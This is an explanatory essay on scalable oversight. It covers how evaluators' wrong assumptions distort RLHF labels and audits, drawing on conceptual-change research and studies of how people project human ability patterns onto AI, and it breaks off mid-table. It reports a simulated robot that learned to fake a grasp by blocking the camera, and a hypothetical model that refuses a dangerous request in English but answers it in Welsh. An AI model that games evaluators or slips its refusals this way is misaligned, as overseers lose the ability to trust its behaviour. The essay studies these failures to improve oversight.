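# How evaluators' wrong assumptions distort their judgement of AI outputs

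## What does it mean for an evaluator to have the wrong structural assumption?

An evaluator (some papers write "overseer") is a person who labels, rates, checks or audits an AI system's outputs. Evaluators rarely see everything the system did, so they fill the gaps with beliefs about how the system works and how the task is structured. If one of these beliefs is wrong, an evaluator can work carefully, follow the instructions and still reach the wrong judgement. Colleagues who hold the same belief will probably make the same mistake.

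In a simple case from 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind used human feedback to train a simulated robot to grasp items. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot instead learned to fake a grasp, by holding its hand where it blocked the camera's view of the item. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, explain that evaluators watching a video sometimes believed the hand was holding a ball when it was merely in front of it, so they gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour. The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

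The error happened only because the video showed little depth and the evaluators also assumed that overlap on the screen meant contact. That assumption works well enough in most footage of hands and balls. It failed here because training favoured whatever looked like a grasp, including a hand in front of the ball.

A structural assumption is a belief about how a system or task is organised, such as which parts depend on which or what predicts what, that determines how a person interprets evidence. It differs from an ordinary prior, which is whatever a person believes before seeing the evidence. For example, "This chatbot is usually right" is a prior about a single quantity, whereas someone who assumes "If the hand covers the ball, the hand has the ball" uses that rule to draw a conclusion from every new clip they see.

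### How human judgements enter AI development

A label is a recorded human judgement of an output, such as a score of four out of five for helpfulness or a choice between two answers to the same question.

In the 2017 experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, contractors read a one- or two-sentence task description and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors spent three to five seconds on the average pair. They could choose one clip, call the two equal or decline to compare them.

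Nobody can label everything a robot does while it learns, so the researchers trained a second program, the reward model, to predict the choices. A reward model takes a clip (or, in a chatbot's case, an answer) and returns a number. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, links the numbers to the choices. If clips A and B have total scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(evaluator prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

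If two clips have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The robot then practises by trial and error, and a learning algorithm shifts its behaviour towards what the reward model scores highly. Evaluators compare new clips, and the cycle repeats.

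This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a system towards outputs that human labels favour. It can work with few labels. OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 choices, which took one evaluator less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of practice. The reward model judged the behaviour that no person watched, and it would have carried over any consistent mistake in those 900 choices.

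Developers of language models follow much the same recipe, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Where a program can verify an answer, as it can for much of mathematics and coding, developers now also train on the result of that check. According to Lambert, preference labels are mainly useful for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

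Audits are the other main way wrong structural assumptions can distort judgement. An audit investigates a system's abilities, behaviour or inner workings, and goes beyond rating single outputs. Auditors choose which tests to run, which records to read and what would count as a warning sign. A wrong structural assumption can therefore distort an audit at an earlier stage than it would distort labelling, because it affects which evidence the auditors collect.

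### Four sources of error

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and an evaluator has to choose between two answers. The evaluator can go wrong in at least four ways, which need different remedies.

An evaluator makes a random slip when they prefer one answer but click on the other. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) re-examined samples from a human feedback dataset and traced some of the unreliable labels to plain mistakes. People are also poor at catching a wrong label afterwards. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. Wu secretly swapped the answers on four trials per person, so that the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. The page did not show the two answers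 side by side, so the result reflects how well people remember a choice more than how carefully they made it. Wu draws a stronger conclusion, that people partly construct such preferences on the spot. If so, some labels never reflected a firm view.

The evaluator may instead be missing relevant information. For example, the tenant may live in a country with its own rules on deposits, but the labelling screen does not show this. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* found a related difficulty with requests for recommendations on topics such as travel, books or music, where a good answer depends on context that the evaluator does not have.

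Salience bias means giving a feature more weight because it is easy to notice, whether or not it is informative. Our evaluator might pick the longer answer just because it fills the screen. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in preference data, including preferring longer answers because they look more helpful and preferring answers that are fluent but wrong.

Finally, suppose one answer cites a specific section of a housing act. The evaluator assumes that anyone who gives a section number must have looked it up, and so trusts the rest of the answer. That would be a fair inference about a human lawyer, but a language model can produce a precise reference without consulting anything, in which case the section number is poor evidence that the advice is sound. The evaluator has clicked the right button and noticed a feature that would matter if the assumption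 held, but is wrong about how language models produce such answers.

To correct a wrong structural assumption, an evaluator has to give up or reorganise an idea, a process education researchers call conceptual change. More evidence of the same kind would not help, because an evaluator who assumes that precise citations make an answer trustworthy would take a second one as a further reason for trust. Other errors don't require conceptual change. Another rater's vote would correct a slip, a line of context would fill a gap, and a reminder to disregard length might weaken a salience bias. Researchers have studied conceptual change mostly in students, so how far their findings apply to people who judge AI needs to be tested separately.

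A wrong structural assumption can overlap with missing information or salience bias. The robot-hand evaluators had both a faulty rule and too little information, and supplying the information was enough to correct the error because they already knew that a grasp requires contact. Someone who favours long answers out of habit has a salience bias, while someone who favours them because they believe length shows thorough work has a structural assumption. A rough test is to point out the preference to evaluators and see whether they defend it, since those who favour length out of habit will tend to disown it.

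### Why a majority does not cancel a shared assumption

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect more of them, which works very well when raters' errors are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If eleven independent raters each judge an answer correctly 80% of the time, the binomial distribution gives a 98.8% chance that the majority is right. Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and share the same better-than-even chance of being right, the chance of a correct majority rises with the size of the group (taking odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

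If all eleven raters share an assumption that leads to the wrong verdict on 30% of the items, they all vote the same wrong way on those items. If each rater is still 80% accurate on the other items, a single rater gets 56% of all items right and the panel of eleven gets 69%. A panel with the same assumption can't get past 70%, however many raters it has.

This version is a little too neat, since some raters will know better. So let each rater be right 40% of the time on the affected items and about 97% of the time on the rest, which averages out at 80% again. A developer who tested these raters one at a time would find them exactly as good as the independent ones. Their majorities are another matter:

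| Number of raters | Independent errors: all items | Shared assumption: affected items | Shared assumption: all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| 11 | 99% | 25% | 77% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 71% |

On the affected items, each added vote is more likely to be wrong than right, so larger panels do worse. Overall, a panel of eleven raters is slightly less accurate than a single rater.

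Real crowds show the same pattern. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes (the capital is Harrisburg), presumably because they remembered a large, historic city and inferred the rest. Giving more weight to confident voters did not correct the answer, as both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also asked art professionals to estimate the prices of artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals' prior was reasonable, since expensive works are rare, but they all applied it, so the vote counted it many times. Although these participants judged cities and artworks, the same arithmetic applies to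 AI outputs. How often evaluators of AI meet items of this kind is an empirical question.

Raters can make the same errors without talking to one another. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* warns against treating votes as statistically independent merely because no voter influenced another. Shared evidence, concepts, methods and hypotheses are common causes of votes, and they usually push errors in the same direction. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter, also titled *Jury Theorems*, considers the case where some problems come with misleading evidence. Even if voters tend to be competent across the whole range of problems, the majority's accuracy approaches a value below 100% as the number of voters grows. Raters who label AI answers typically work from the same instructions and screen layout, and many will have formed their ideas about chatbots from the same few products.

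There is direct evidence that people who label AI outputs make errors that are not purely random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that the standard pipeline relies on aggregating conflicting labels to recover a true signal. They accept this for tasks where one answer is clearly better and disagreement is mostly noise. In two RLHF datasets, however, they found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions, and that removing the most inconsistent evaluators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They attribute much of the problem to weak or improvised preferences, so the finding is evidence against the assumption of random noise but doesn't show that wrong structural assumptions are the cause.

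Many quality checks look for disagreement, so, like majority votes, they can miss assumptions that evaluators share. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023), a study of an industrial labelling programme for search, discusses the practice of flagging labels that differ from a model's predictions. If the model and the human annotators misread the same items in the same way, nothing gets flagged. Asking one evaluator the same question twice can also miss a wrong assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and who would pass any test of consistency.

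The formula for the original reward model accounts for evaluators who make random errors, but not for evaluators who are consistently wrong. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random. This caps the predicted chance of any choice at 95%, which limits how much a stray click can affect the reward model.

### When evaluators cannot check the output

A wrong assumption does the least harm when the evaluator can test it. An evaluator who believes that tidy code is working code will find out otherwise by running it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2017 that its algorithm was only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct, and evaluators have to rely more on intuition when they have fewer ways to check an output directly.

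Lang and Forré separate two ways in which that happens. An evaluator may see only part of what the system did, as with the single camera. Or everything may be in view and the evaluator may lack the competence to judge it, as when a system offers a proof of a mathematical conjecture and the evaluator cannot tell whether it is correct. White lines on the screen help with the first difficulty and do nothing for the second. Both should become more common as systems improve, and researchers call the general problem scalable oversight: how people can supervise systems whose abilities exceed their own. (Lang and Forré's own proposal is to write down a belief model, a formal description of what the evaluator thinks the AI did given what the evaluator saw, and to interpret the label in that light.)

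The spread of automatic checking may worsen the problem for the labels that humans still provide. If developers train on verified answers wherever a program can verify them, a larger share of human labels will cover cases with no independent check. Without an answer key, nobody can easily find out which items make up the 30%. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that a voter who is wrong more often than right could become competent by reversing every vote. But the voter would first have to know that they are usually wrong, and evaluators who cannot check the output have little chance of finding out.

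## How do learners' existing ideas change what they take from evidence?

Evaluators with a wrong structural assumption sometimes come across evidence against it, such as an invented citation or a model's failure on a task they expected to be easy for it. Since the mid-1970s, researchers on conceptual change have studied how science students respond to evidence that contradicts their ideas. *A History of Conceptual Change Research* (diSessa, 2014) contrasts conceptual change with memorising facts or practising a skill, because students have to build new ideas in the context of old ones, and the old ones limit what they can learn.

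diSessa's example is a ball thrown straight up. Physicists hold that only gravity acts on the ball once it has left the hand (ignoring air resistance). Gravity slows the ball to a stop and then speeds it up on the way down. Many students describe two forces instead: the hand gives the ball an upward force, which gradually dies away until it balances gravity at the top, and then gravity wins. These students could watch a hundred throws without noticing a problem, because in every one the ball rises, slows, stops and falls, just as they expect.

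### Seven responses to contrary evidence

Anomalous data are data that a person's current theory cannot explain, where "theory" can mean any belief about how something works. Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, gathered cases from classrooms, psychology experiments and the history of science, and proposed that people respond in one of seven ways:

1. Ignore the data. A ninth-grader believed that mustard causes colds and that Mars bars do not. She saw records in which neither food went with colds. She read the Mars bar records correctly, but for mustard she pointed to two cases where people caught colds and passed over two where they didn't.
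2. Reject the data. Students who thought that a light bulb uses up electric current saw meters on either side of a bulb give the same reading. Some of them said the apparatus was broken.
3. Exclude the data from what the theory covers. Children of six or seven who believed that blocks balance at their middle could not balance blocks with lead hidden at one end. They declared those blocks impossible to balance and stopped worrying about them.
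4. Hold the data in abeyance. An undergraduate read about experiments that support quantum mechanics but kept his belief that objects have definite properties whether or not anyone observes them. He wrote, "Not sure--I'll tell you in 20 years."
5. Reinterpret the data. A student guessed that a city child had made a drawing, because it showed a television character and city children watch more television. On learning that a farm child had drawn it, the student decided that the character came from the farm child's imagination.
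6. Make a peripheral change to the theory. Some young children who think the Earth is flat hear from adults that it is round, and conclude that it is a flat disc.
7. Change the theory. Three of twelve students who thought that an object's weight determines how much water it displaces switched to volume after seeing contrary results.

Of the seven responses to anomalous data that Chinn and Brewer describe, only the last, changing the theory, gives up a core belief. They found all seven among scientists, other adults and children. In an earlier paper, *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (1992), they sorted the responses by whether the person accepts the data as valid, explains them, and changes the theory.

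The table below applies this scheme to an invented auditor, who assumes that a model which refuses a dangerous request in English will refuse it in any language. During a test, the model answers the request in Welsh.

| Response | Accepts the output as real? | Explains it? | Changes the belief? | What the auditor might do or think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | No | No | No | Leaves the transcript out of the notes |
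| Rejecting | No | Yes | No | "The logging tool must have mixed up two transcripts." |
| Excluding | Perhaps | No | No | "That's a translation problem, and this is a safety audit." |
| Holding in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | "Odd, but the developer will find a reason that fits." |
| Reinterpreting | Yes | Yes | No | "The answer is too vague to help anyone, so it amounts to a refusal." |
| Peripheral change | Yes | Yes | Slightly | "Refusals carry over to every language except Welsh." |
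| Theory change | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Refusals depend on the language, so each one needs its own test." |

Several of these responses could be sensible. Logging tools do mix up transcripts, and Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller's estimate that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great discovery will be right 95% of the time. Rejecting the transcript is a mistake only if the auditor doesn't check the log. Peripheral change may be harder to spot because the auditor has plainly learned something, but an auditor who adds an exception for Welsh still has no reason to test Swahili.

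Stronger evidence against a theory does not always persuade people more. In Chinn and Brewer's (1993) *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*, 64 undergraduates read a text arguing that a meteor caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period. Half then read a weak finding against the theory, from a single study with few details of its method. The other half read a strong version, which the researchers had written to answer earlier students' objections. Belief in the two versions was almost the same, at 5.4 and 5.6 out of 10. Seven of the sixteen students who rejected the strong version attacked one of its two independent lines of evidence and ignored the other.

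The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the students found objections to evidence that the researchers had designed to rule them out. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found that people were less likely to abandon the meteor theory if they had first read more evidence for it. That is reasonable, since a well-supported theory should be harder to overturn. It becomes a problem when the earlier support is weaker than it looks, as when an evaluator counts every precise citation as another sign of reliability.

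### What kind of thing is a misconception?

Researchers disagree about what students are thinking when they get the thrown-ball problem wrong, and the answer affects how hard the error should be to correct.

One view is that misconceptions belong to a coherent framework. The best-known evidence for this view comes from Vosniadou and Brewer's studies of how children picture the Earth. Some children described a flat disc, and others described two Earths, a flat one where people live and a round one in space. Children can work out what follows from these models, such as that a disc-shaped Earth has an edge people could fall off. According to diSessa, Vosniadou holds that deeper assumptions, which she calls a framework theory, restrict the models a child can build. A child can switch models fairly easily, but the framework takes a long time to change. On this view, correcting individual answers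 will achieve little until the underlying assumptions change.

Chi (2013), in *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It*, is more optimistic that such models can be corrected. In Vosniadou and Brewer's data, 12 of 20 children had a spherical model of the Earth by fifth grade. In Chi's own work on blood circulation, about half of the students started with a "single loop" model, in which the heart adds oxygen to the blood and pumps it round the body. (In fact the heart sends blood to the lungs for oxygen, and the blood returns to the heart before going to the rest of the body.) Five of eight such students reached the correct model after reading a text and explaining it to themselves.

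A reader can fit a true fact into a false model. Those students had to overcome this difficulty, and it matters for evaluators too. The text said, for example, that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs. A reader with the single-loop model can accept this without seeing any conflict, by supposing that the blood delivers oxygen to the lungs as it does to every other organ. Across Chi's studies, 22 students with the single-loop model held from 5 to 35 correct beliefs about circulation, so knowing more facts did not guarantee a better model.

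Chi thinks especially stubborn misconceptions are category mistakes. Many students treat heat as stuff that objects contain and that can leak out, whereas physicists treat it as a process, the motion of molecules. A teacher who says "coldness does not flow from the ice into the water" contradicts what the student said but doesn't correct the category, and the student may wonder what flows instead. To change categories, students have to realise that they have put the idea in the wrong one, and they need to know the right one. A child who thinks whales are fish can accept that they are mammals because the child already knows about mammals. Many students have no suitable category for heat, so they have to be taught one first. Chi therefore expects everyday experience and ordinary schooling to leave these mistakes uncorrected, and she notes that they persist from elementary school to college.

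diSessa himself defends a third view, "knowledge in pieces". He argues that people have hundreds or thousands of small intuitions about the physical world, loosely organised and sensitive to context. One of them is that more effort brings more result and more resistance brings less. This isn't a misconception at all, and it makes Ohm's law in electricity easy to learn. Even the two-force story of the ball contains useful pieces, since the "force" that the ball carries upwards is roughly what physicists call momentum. If diSessa is right, there is no single false theory to overthrow. Correction is slow for a different reason: learners have to find out, in many separate contexts, which intuition applies.

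diSessa reports that the evidence for coherence is ambiguous and contested, and he believes the field is moving his way, though he is a party to the dispute. Success in the classroom has not settled it. By his account almost every teaching method inspired by this research works, whichever theory its designers favoured, and none is clearly superior. The three views may also each be right about different ideas.

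These accounts make different predictions about evaluators. The evaluator in the deposit example trusts an answer because it cites a section of a housing act. If the evaluator has a coherent mental model in which chatbots look things up as lawyers do, the same mistake should appear in medicine and history, and correcting the model should help in all three fields. If the evaluator has put the chatbot in the wrong category, perhaps that of a reference work, they will take a single false citation for a misprint. If the evaluator is only applying a loose intuition that precise people are careful, a warning about legal citations might help with legal answers but not with a drug dose given to two decimal places.

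### When learners misperceive the evidence

The students who blamed the electrical apparatus had at least read the meters correctly. In other cases, learners get the observation itself wrong.

In a study at two large universities, introductory physics students predicted the outcomes of lecture demonstrations, then reported what they had seen, both immediately and several weeks later. About one observation in five contradicted what had happened. Students who already understood the physics were more likely to see and remember the demonstration correctly. Making a prediction first raised the chance of a correct observation by roughly 20%, whether or not the prediction was right. Students learned the underlying concept only if they had observed the outcome correctly.

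Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2004), in *Classroom Demonstrations*, found that students learn little from watching a demonstration. They ran seven demonstrations in a Harvard physics course with 133 students and rotated the class groups through four conditions. At the end of the semester, 122 students answered questions about the same physical situations, predicting what would happen and explaining why.

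| Condition | Correct outcome | Correct explanation | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 61% | 22% | none |
| Watched, heard explanation | 70% | 24% | 11 minutes |
| Predicted first, then watched and heard explanation | 77% | 30% | 13 minutes |
| Predicted, watched, discussed, heard explanation | 82% | 32% | 21 minutes |

Students who had only watched were somewhat better at giving the outcome, but any improvement in their explanations was within chance variation. Crouch and colleagues did not ask students what they had seen, so the experiment does not show how many of them misperceived the demonstration. However, the Mazur Group's *Classroom demonstrations*, a web page from the Harvard laboratory behind the study, states that many students alter their memory of a demonstration to match their own ideas.

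Like the students who only watched, evaluators who compare outputs often make no prediction first. The contractors in the 2017 robot experiments, for example, chose between two clips without having to predict what the robot would do. It is worth testing whether making a prediction would help evaluators observe more accurately, as it helped the students.

Clear explanations also teach less when they leave out common misconceptions. In *Saying the wrong thing*, Muller, Bewes and colleagues randomly assigned first-year physics students at the University of Sydney to one of four online videos about Newton's first and second laws. The students took the same 26-question test before and after watching. Average scores rose by 1.77 marks with a concise, correct seven-minute lecture, and by 2.41 when the lecture included interesting extra material. They rose by 4.41 with a version that also stated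 and refuted common misconceptions, and by 4.77 with a dialogue in which a tutor corrected a student's misconceptions. Compared with the concise lecture, the two videos that addressed misconceptions had effect sizes of 0.79 and 0.83 standard deviations, which are large for a video of about ten minutes.

The analysis covered 364 of the 678 students who took part. Muller and colleagues excluded students who dropped out, rushed the tests or watched more than one video, among other reasons, so the groups they compared were no longer exactly those formed by random assignment. But the gap was wide, and the videos contained the same correct physics.

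Muller and Sharma (2012), in *Tackling misconceptions in introductory physics using multimedia presentations*, draw on work with more than a thousand students over three years to give two reasons why students can learn so little from a good lecture. Misconceptions give students a false sense of knowing, so they put less effort into learning, and misconceptions also interfere with memories of what the students have just learned. Chinn and Brewer describe a middle-school student, Maria, who shows the first problem. She read a passage that used milk to explain that all food can be traced back to plants, then said that she already knew most of it and that it was about how we get milk from cows. An evaluator who skims labelling guidelines and finds them obvious may be making the same mistake.

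### Old ideas survive beside new ones

In *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching*, Potvin (2017) reviews several kinds of evidence and argues that students usually keep their old idea even after teaching has led them to give the right answer.

Experiments on response times, by Shtulman, Babai and others, compare science questions where a common misconception suggests the wrong answer with similar questions where it does no harm. People who answer both correctly take longer over the first sort, as if something were getting in the way. Brain-imaging studies find that when experts answer such counterintuitive questions, they show activity typical of inhibition, the mental process of holding back a response. In another study, adults who had to answer quickly were more inclined to accept explanations in terms of purpose, of the kind that children prefer. (An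 example would be that rain falls so that plants can grow.)

Potvin's claim that surviving misconceptions are the only possible explanation of the delays and the brain activity seems too strong. People might answer counterintuitive questions more slowly for other reasons, however carefully researchers match the questions, and a pattern of brain activity rarely points to just one mental process. The time-pressure result is harder to explain in other ways, because people actually give the childlike answers again. Together, the studies are good evidence that learning often adds a competing idea without removing the old one. This fits diSessa's view, since intuitions that depend on context can stay available after a person learns when not to use them.

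Evaluators may fall back on wrong assumptions when they work quickly, and the contractors in 2017 took only seconds over a typical pair of clips. An evaluator could pass a training quiz on the unreliability of precise citations, taking a minute over each question, and then go back to trusting them by the hundredth comparison. This remains a conjecture about labelling, because the studies that Potvin reviews used science and geometry questions.

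### Should contrary evidence change people's minds at all?

Ohlsson (2013), in *Beyond Evidence-Based Belief Formation*, argues that it is unsurprising when students keep their beliefs in the face of contrary evidence, because people take most of their general beliefs from sources they trust or derive them from other beliefs. Many adults, for example, have an opinion on whether austerity helps an economy, but very few of them formed it by looking at data. Most research on how students respond to contrary evidence treats the persistence of their beliefs as a puzzle. In his view, this is because researchers start from an ideal of how people ought to manage beliefs and then look for reasons why people fall short of it. He compares them to the astronomers who assumed that planets ought to move in circles and spent two thousand years explaining the deviations.

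Ohlsson proposes that beliefs compete on cognitive utility, a running measure of how well each has served as a basis for action. He adapts two formulas from ACT-R, John Anderson's computer model of human cognition. In simplified form, the chance that a person acts on belief i is its share of the total utility of all the beliefs that apply:

P(i) = u(i) / [u(1) + u(2) + ...]

After the person acts, the belief's utility moves part of the way towards the reward R:

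new u(i) = old u(i) + α × [R − old u(i)]

Suppose an old belief has a utility of 0.8 and a new one 0.2, success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, and α is 0.1 (all illustrative numbers). The person acts on the old belief 80% of the time. One failure lowers its utility to 0.72, and the person still acts on it 78% of the time. If the new belief's utility stayed at 0.2, the old one would have to fail fourteen times to drop below it. A single contradiction is enough to refute a belief in logic, but here it barely changes how often the person acts on that belief. Beliefs change mainly because people use a newer belief and it succeeds.

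Ohlsson says that his case against evidence-based belief rests on informal observations, and he offers the utility theory as a conjecture. Evidence can still influence what people believe. Chinn and Brewer describe an experiment by Burbules and Linn in which many adolescents experimented and worked out the correct rule for how much water an object displaces. Even if Ohlsson describes people correctly, a developer who collects labels still needs the labels to be accurate.

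Ohlsson's theory raises the question of what counts as success in evaluation work. An evaluator rarely finds out whether the preferred answer was true. More often, success means that the label passed a quality check or matched other people's labels. If the other evaluators share the wrong assumption, each agreement counts as a success, and on Ohlsson's account the assumption should grow stronger with practice.

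### From learners to evaluators

None of the participants in these studies were judging an AI system, but some of the findings should carry over because they don't seem to depend on age or subject. Scientists and schoolchildren protect their theories from contrary data in the same six ways, and there is no obvious reason why evaluators would be different. Chinn and Brewer also describe experiments by Gorman that resemble evaluation more closely than most physics lessons do. Participants had to discover a hidden rule, and Gorman told them that any result contradicting their hypothesis had a 20% chance of being an error. They often dismissed such results as errors, and groups found it harder to abandon a rule even when they had clearly disproved it. Evaluators can always dismiss contrary results in the same way, because they know that some logs and labels are faulty.

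Evaluators' assumptions about chatbots might be easier to change than the two-force theory of the ball. People form their ideas about moving objects over a lifetime of throwing and catching, but most have used chatbots for only a few years. However, evaluators may be applying lifelong ideas about people to chatbots, and those could be just as hard to change.

The biggest difference between a physics student and an evaluator is that the student has a teacher who knows the answer. In Burbules and Linn's experiment, the adolescents who kept their theory after experimenting changed it once somebody told them the correct principle. Offering students a rival theory made no difference in Chinn and Brewer's meteor experiment, perhaps because the students had little need for any theory of the extinction. Chi chose her examples from science partly because people can fairly easily agree on what is correct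 there. Evaluators can sometimes find out what is correct too, for example by having someone look up the housing act or run the code. But when nobody can explain an output, there may be no one who can tell an auditor which of the seven responses is right. Chi's remedy for category mistakes also requires a correct category to move to, and it isn't obvious that "person", "search engine" or "reference work" is the right one for a language model.

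## Do people assume that AI abilities are arranged like human abilities?

People often guess what a language model can do by reasoning as if it were a person. A person who can solve a hard equation can almost always add fractions, so a teacher learns a lot about a pupil from a few questions. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) defines human projection as the assumption that whatever predicts human performance also predicts AI performance. This assumption is structural because it determines what one success or failure implies about untested tasks.

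The experiments in this section had people judge AI systems, unlike the research on science students. The participants were mostly members of the public from online panels, not professional labellers or auditors.

### What one mistake implies

Dreyfuss and Raux start from an "ability model" of how people judge one another. In this model, each person has a single level of ability within a field such as mathematics, and each task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. They also assume that failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy, and that success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard. Examiners make similar assumptions when they score standardised tests.

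Suppose that a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong candidates fail 2% of easy items and 50% of hard ones, while weak candidates fail 40% and 90%. By Bayes' rule, a single failure gives

P(strong, after failing an easy item) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.40) ≈ 5%

P(strong, after failing a hard item) = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.90) ≈ 36%

Evaluators then apply the verdict to everything else. Before any evidence, this candidate had a 30% chance of solving a hard item. That chance falls to 24% after one failure on a hard item, and to 12% after one failure on an easy item.

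This reasoning is sound for people. But suppose an AI's mistakes are unrelated to how hard people find the items, and a strong version fails 10% of all items while a weak version fails 30%. A failure on any item then leaves a 25% chance that the AI is strong. Someone who applies the human figures will judge the AI too harshly after it fails an easy item and too leniently after it fails a hard one.

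Projection can also be partial. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives for the AI as a weighted average:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

At λ = 1 the person projects fully, and at λ = 0 not at all.

### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice items from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for school pupils. They defined an item's human difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong, then gave every item to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, against 67% for the average adult. It failed about a fifth of the items at every level of human difficulty, including those that nearly all the adults solved.

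In the prediction study, 222 participants estimated how likely a random person was to solve each of ten items, and 911 others did the same for ChatGPT. Participants first tried each item themselves, and they earned money for accurate estimates. Estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest items to 65% on the hardest, while estimates for people fell about twice as steeply, from 85% to 30%. Participants overestimated ChatGPT on easy items and underestimated it on hard ones.

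The slope for ChatGPT may be gentler because participants thought it was better at mathematics than people are, and strong candidates' scores fall less as items get harder. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people produced nearly the same slope as those who judged ChatGPT. The gentler slope therefore need not mean that participants only half projected the human pattern onto ChatGPT.

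Participants then saw the result on one more item and revised an earlier estimate. As the ability model predicts, a success raised estimates more if the item was hard for humans, and a failure lowered them more if the item was easy for them. Difficulty mattered about twice as much after successes as after failures, so there is evidence that people read too much into mistakes on easy items, but it is weaker than the evidence that successes on hard items impress them.

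People judge AI mistakes not only by the difficulty of the task but also by how easily a person could make them. ParentData.org, a website for parents, has a chatbot called Dewey that matches each question to a set of human-checked answers. When Dewey fails, it gives sound advice about something else. When parents asked which brand of car seat to buy, one answer explained where to install the seat and another discussed brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the mistake about installation.

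In a field study, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents three successful conversations with Dewey, a parenting chatbot, followed by two failures. They randomly assigned each parent to see failures that were either reasonable by human standards or bizarre. Other parents had rated both kinds equally useless. Belief in the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% more after bizarre failures than after reasonable ones, and trust fell 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw bizarre failures chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people in the bizarre-failure group (1.3%) and 15 in the other group (3.3%) used the chatbot within three weeks, so the evidence about actual use is limited.

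Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, so the bizarre failures put people off a good tool. But these parents may not have reasoned badly. Someone who knows nothing about text matching might reasonably think that a system that confuses car seats with baby food is crude.

### Why experience need not correct the belief

Because people can learn little from one result, Dreyfuss and Raux also gave participants feedback on 60 items, 30 easy and 30 hard. Participants delegated each item to a random human or to an AI, then found out whether the one they chose had solved it. Humans solved 78% of the easy items and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants chose who would answer ten more items of each type. The best policy was to use the AI only for hard items.

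Some participants were given "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others were given a "black box", which the instructions described without mentioning humans. Of the participants given Morgan, 34% handed everything to the AI, compared with 15% of those given the black box. The share who found the best policy was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box.

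These percentages come from 117 people who knew that the easy items were at grade-school level and the hard ones at high-school level. In an earlier sample of 309 people who did not know this, the black-box description also reduced over-adoption, but it did not lead more people to the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample misjudged which items humans found hard. The black-box description also lowered initial expectations of the AI, but it still reduced over-adoption after the researchers adjusted for this.

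Over-adoption did little harm in this experiment. On average, the best policy yields 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to humans. The mistake was also easy to make. If a participant split the 30 easy items evenly between the AI and the humans, the AI would do at least as well on them about 30% of the time by luck. Some over-adopters may therefore have drawn a fair conclusion from a misleading sample. Luck does not explain why Morgan and the black box led to different decisions, since both had the same success rates.

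More evidence would not necessarily correct people's beliefs about AI. Dreyfuss and Raux explain why using the Berk-Nash equilibrium, an idea from economics. In this equilibrium, a person acts sensibly given a belief, and the belief is the best explanation their model allows for the evidence their actions produce. The belief can still be wrong, because the model may not include the true explanation.

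The table shows what a manager who projects fully would conclude from unlimited evidence. Such a manager thinks that a single number, ability, explains the AI's results on every item. The calculation uses the success rates from the experiment and the simplest formula from exam scoring, in which the chance of success is 1 / [1 + exp(difficulty − ability)].

| Manager uses the AI for | Manager sees | Forecast for easy items (humans: 78%) | Forecast for hard items (humans: 23%) | Next decision |
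|---|---|---|---|---|
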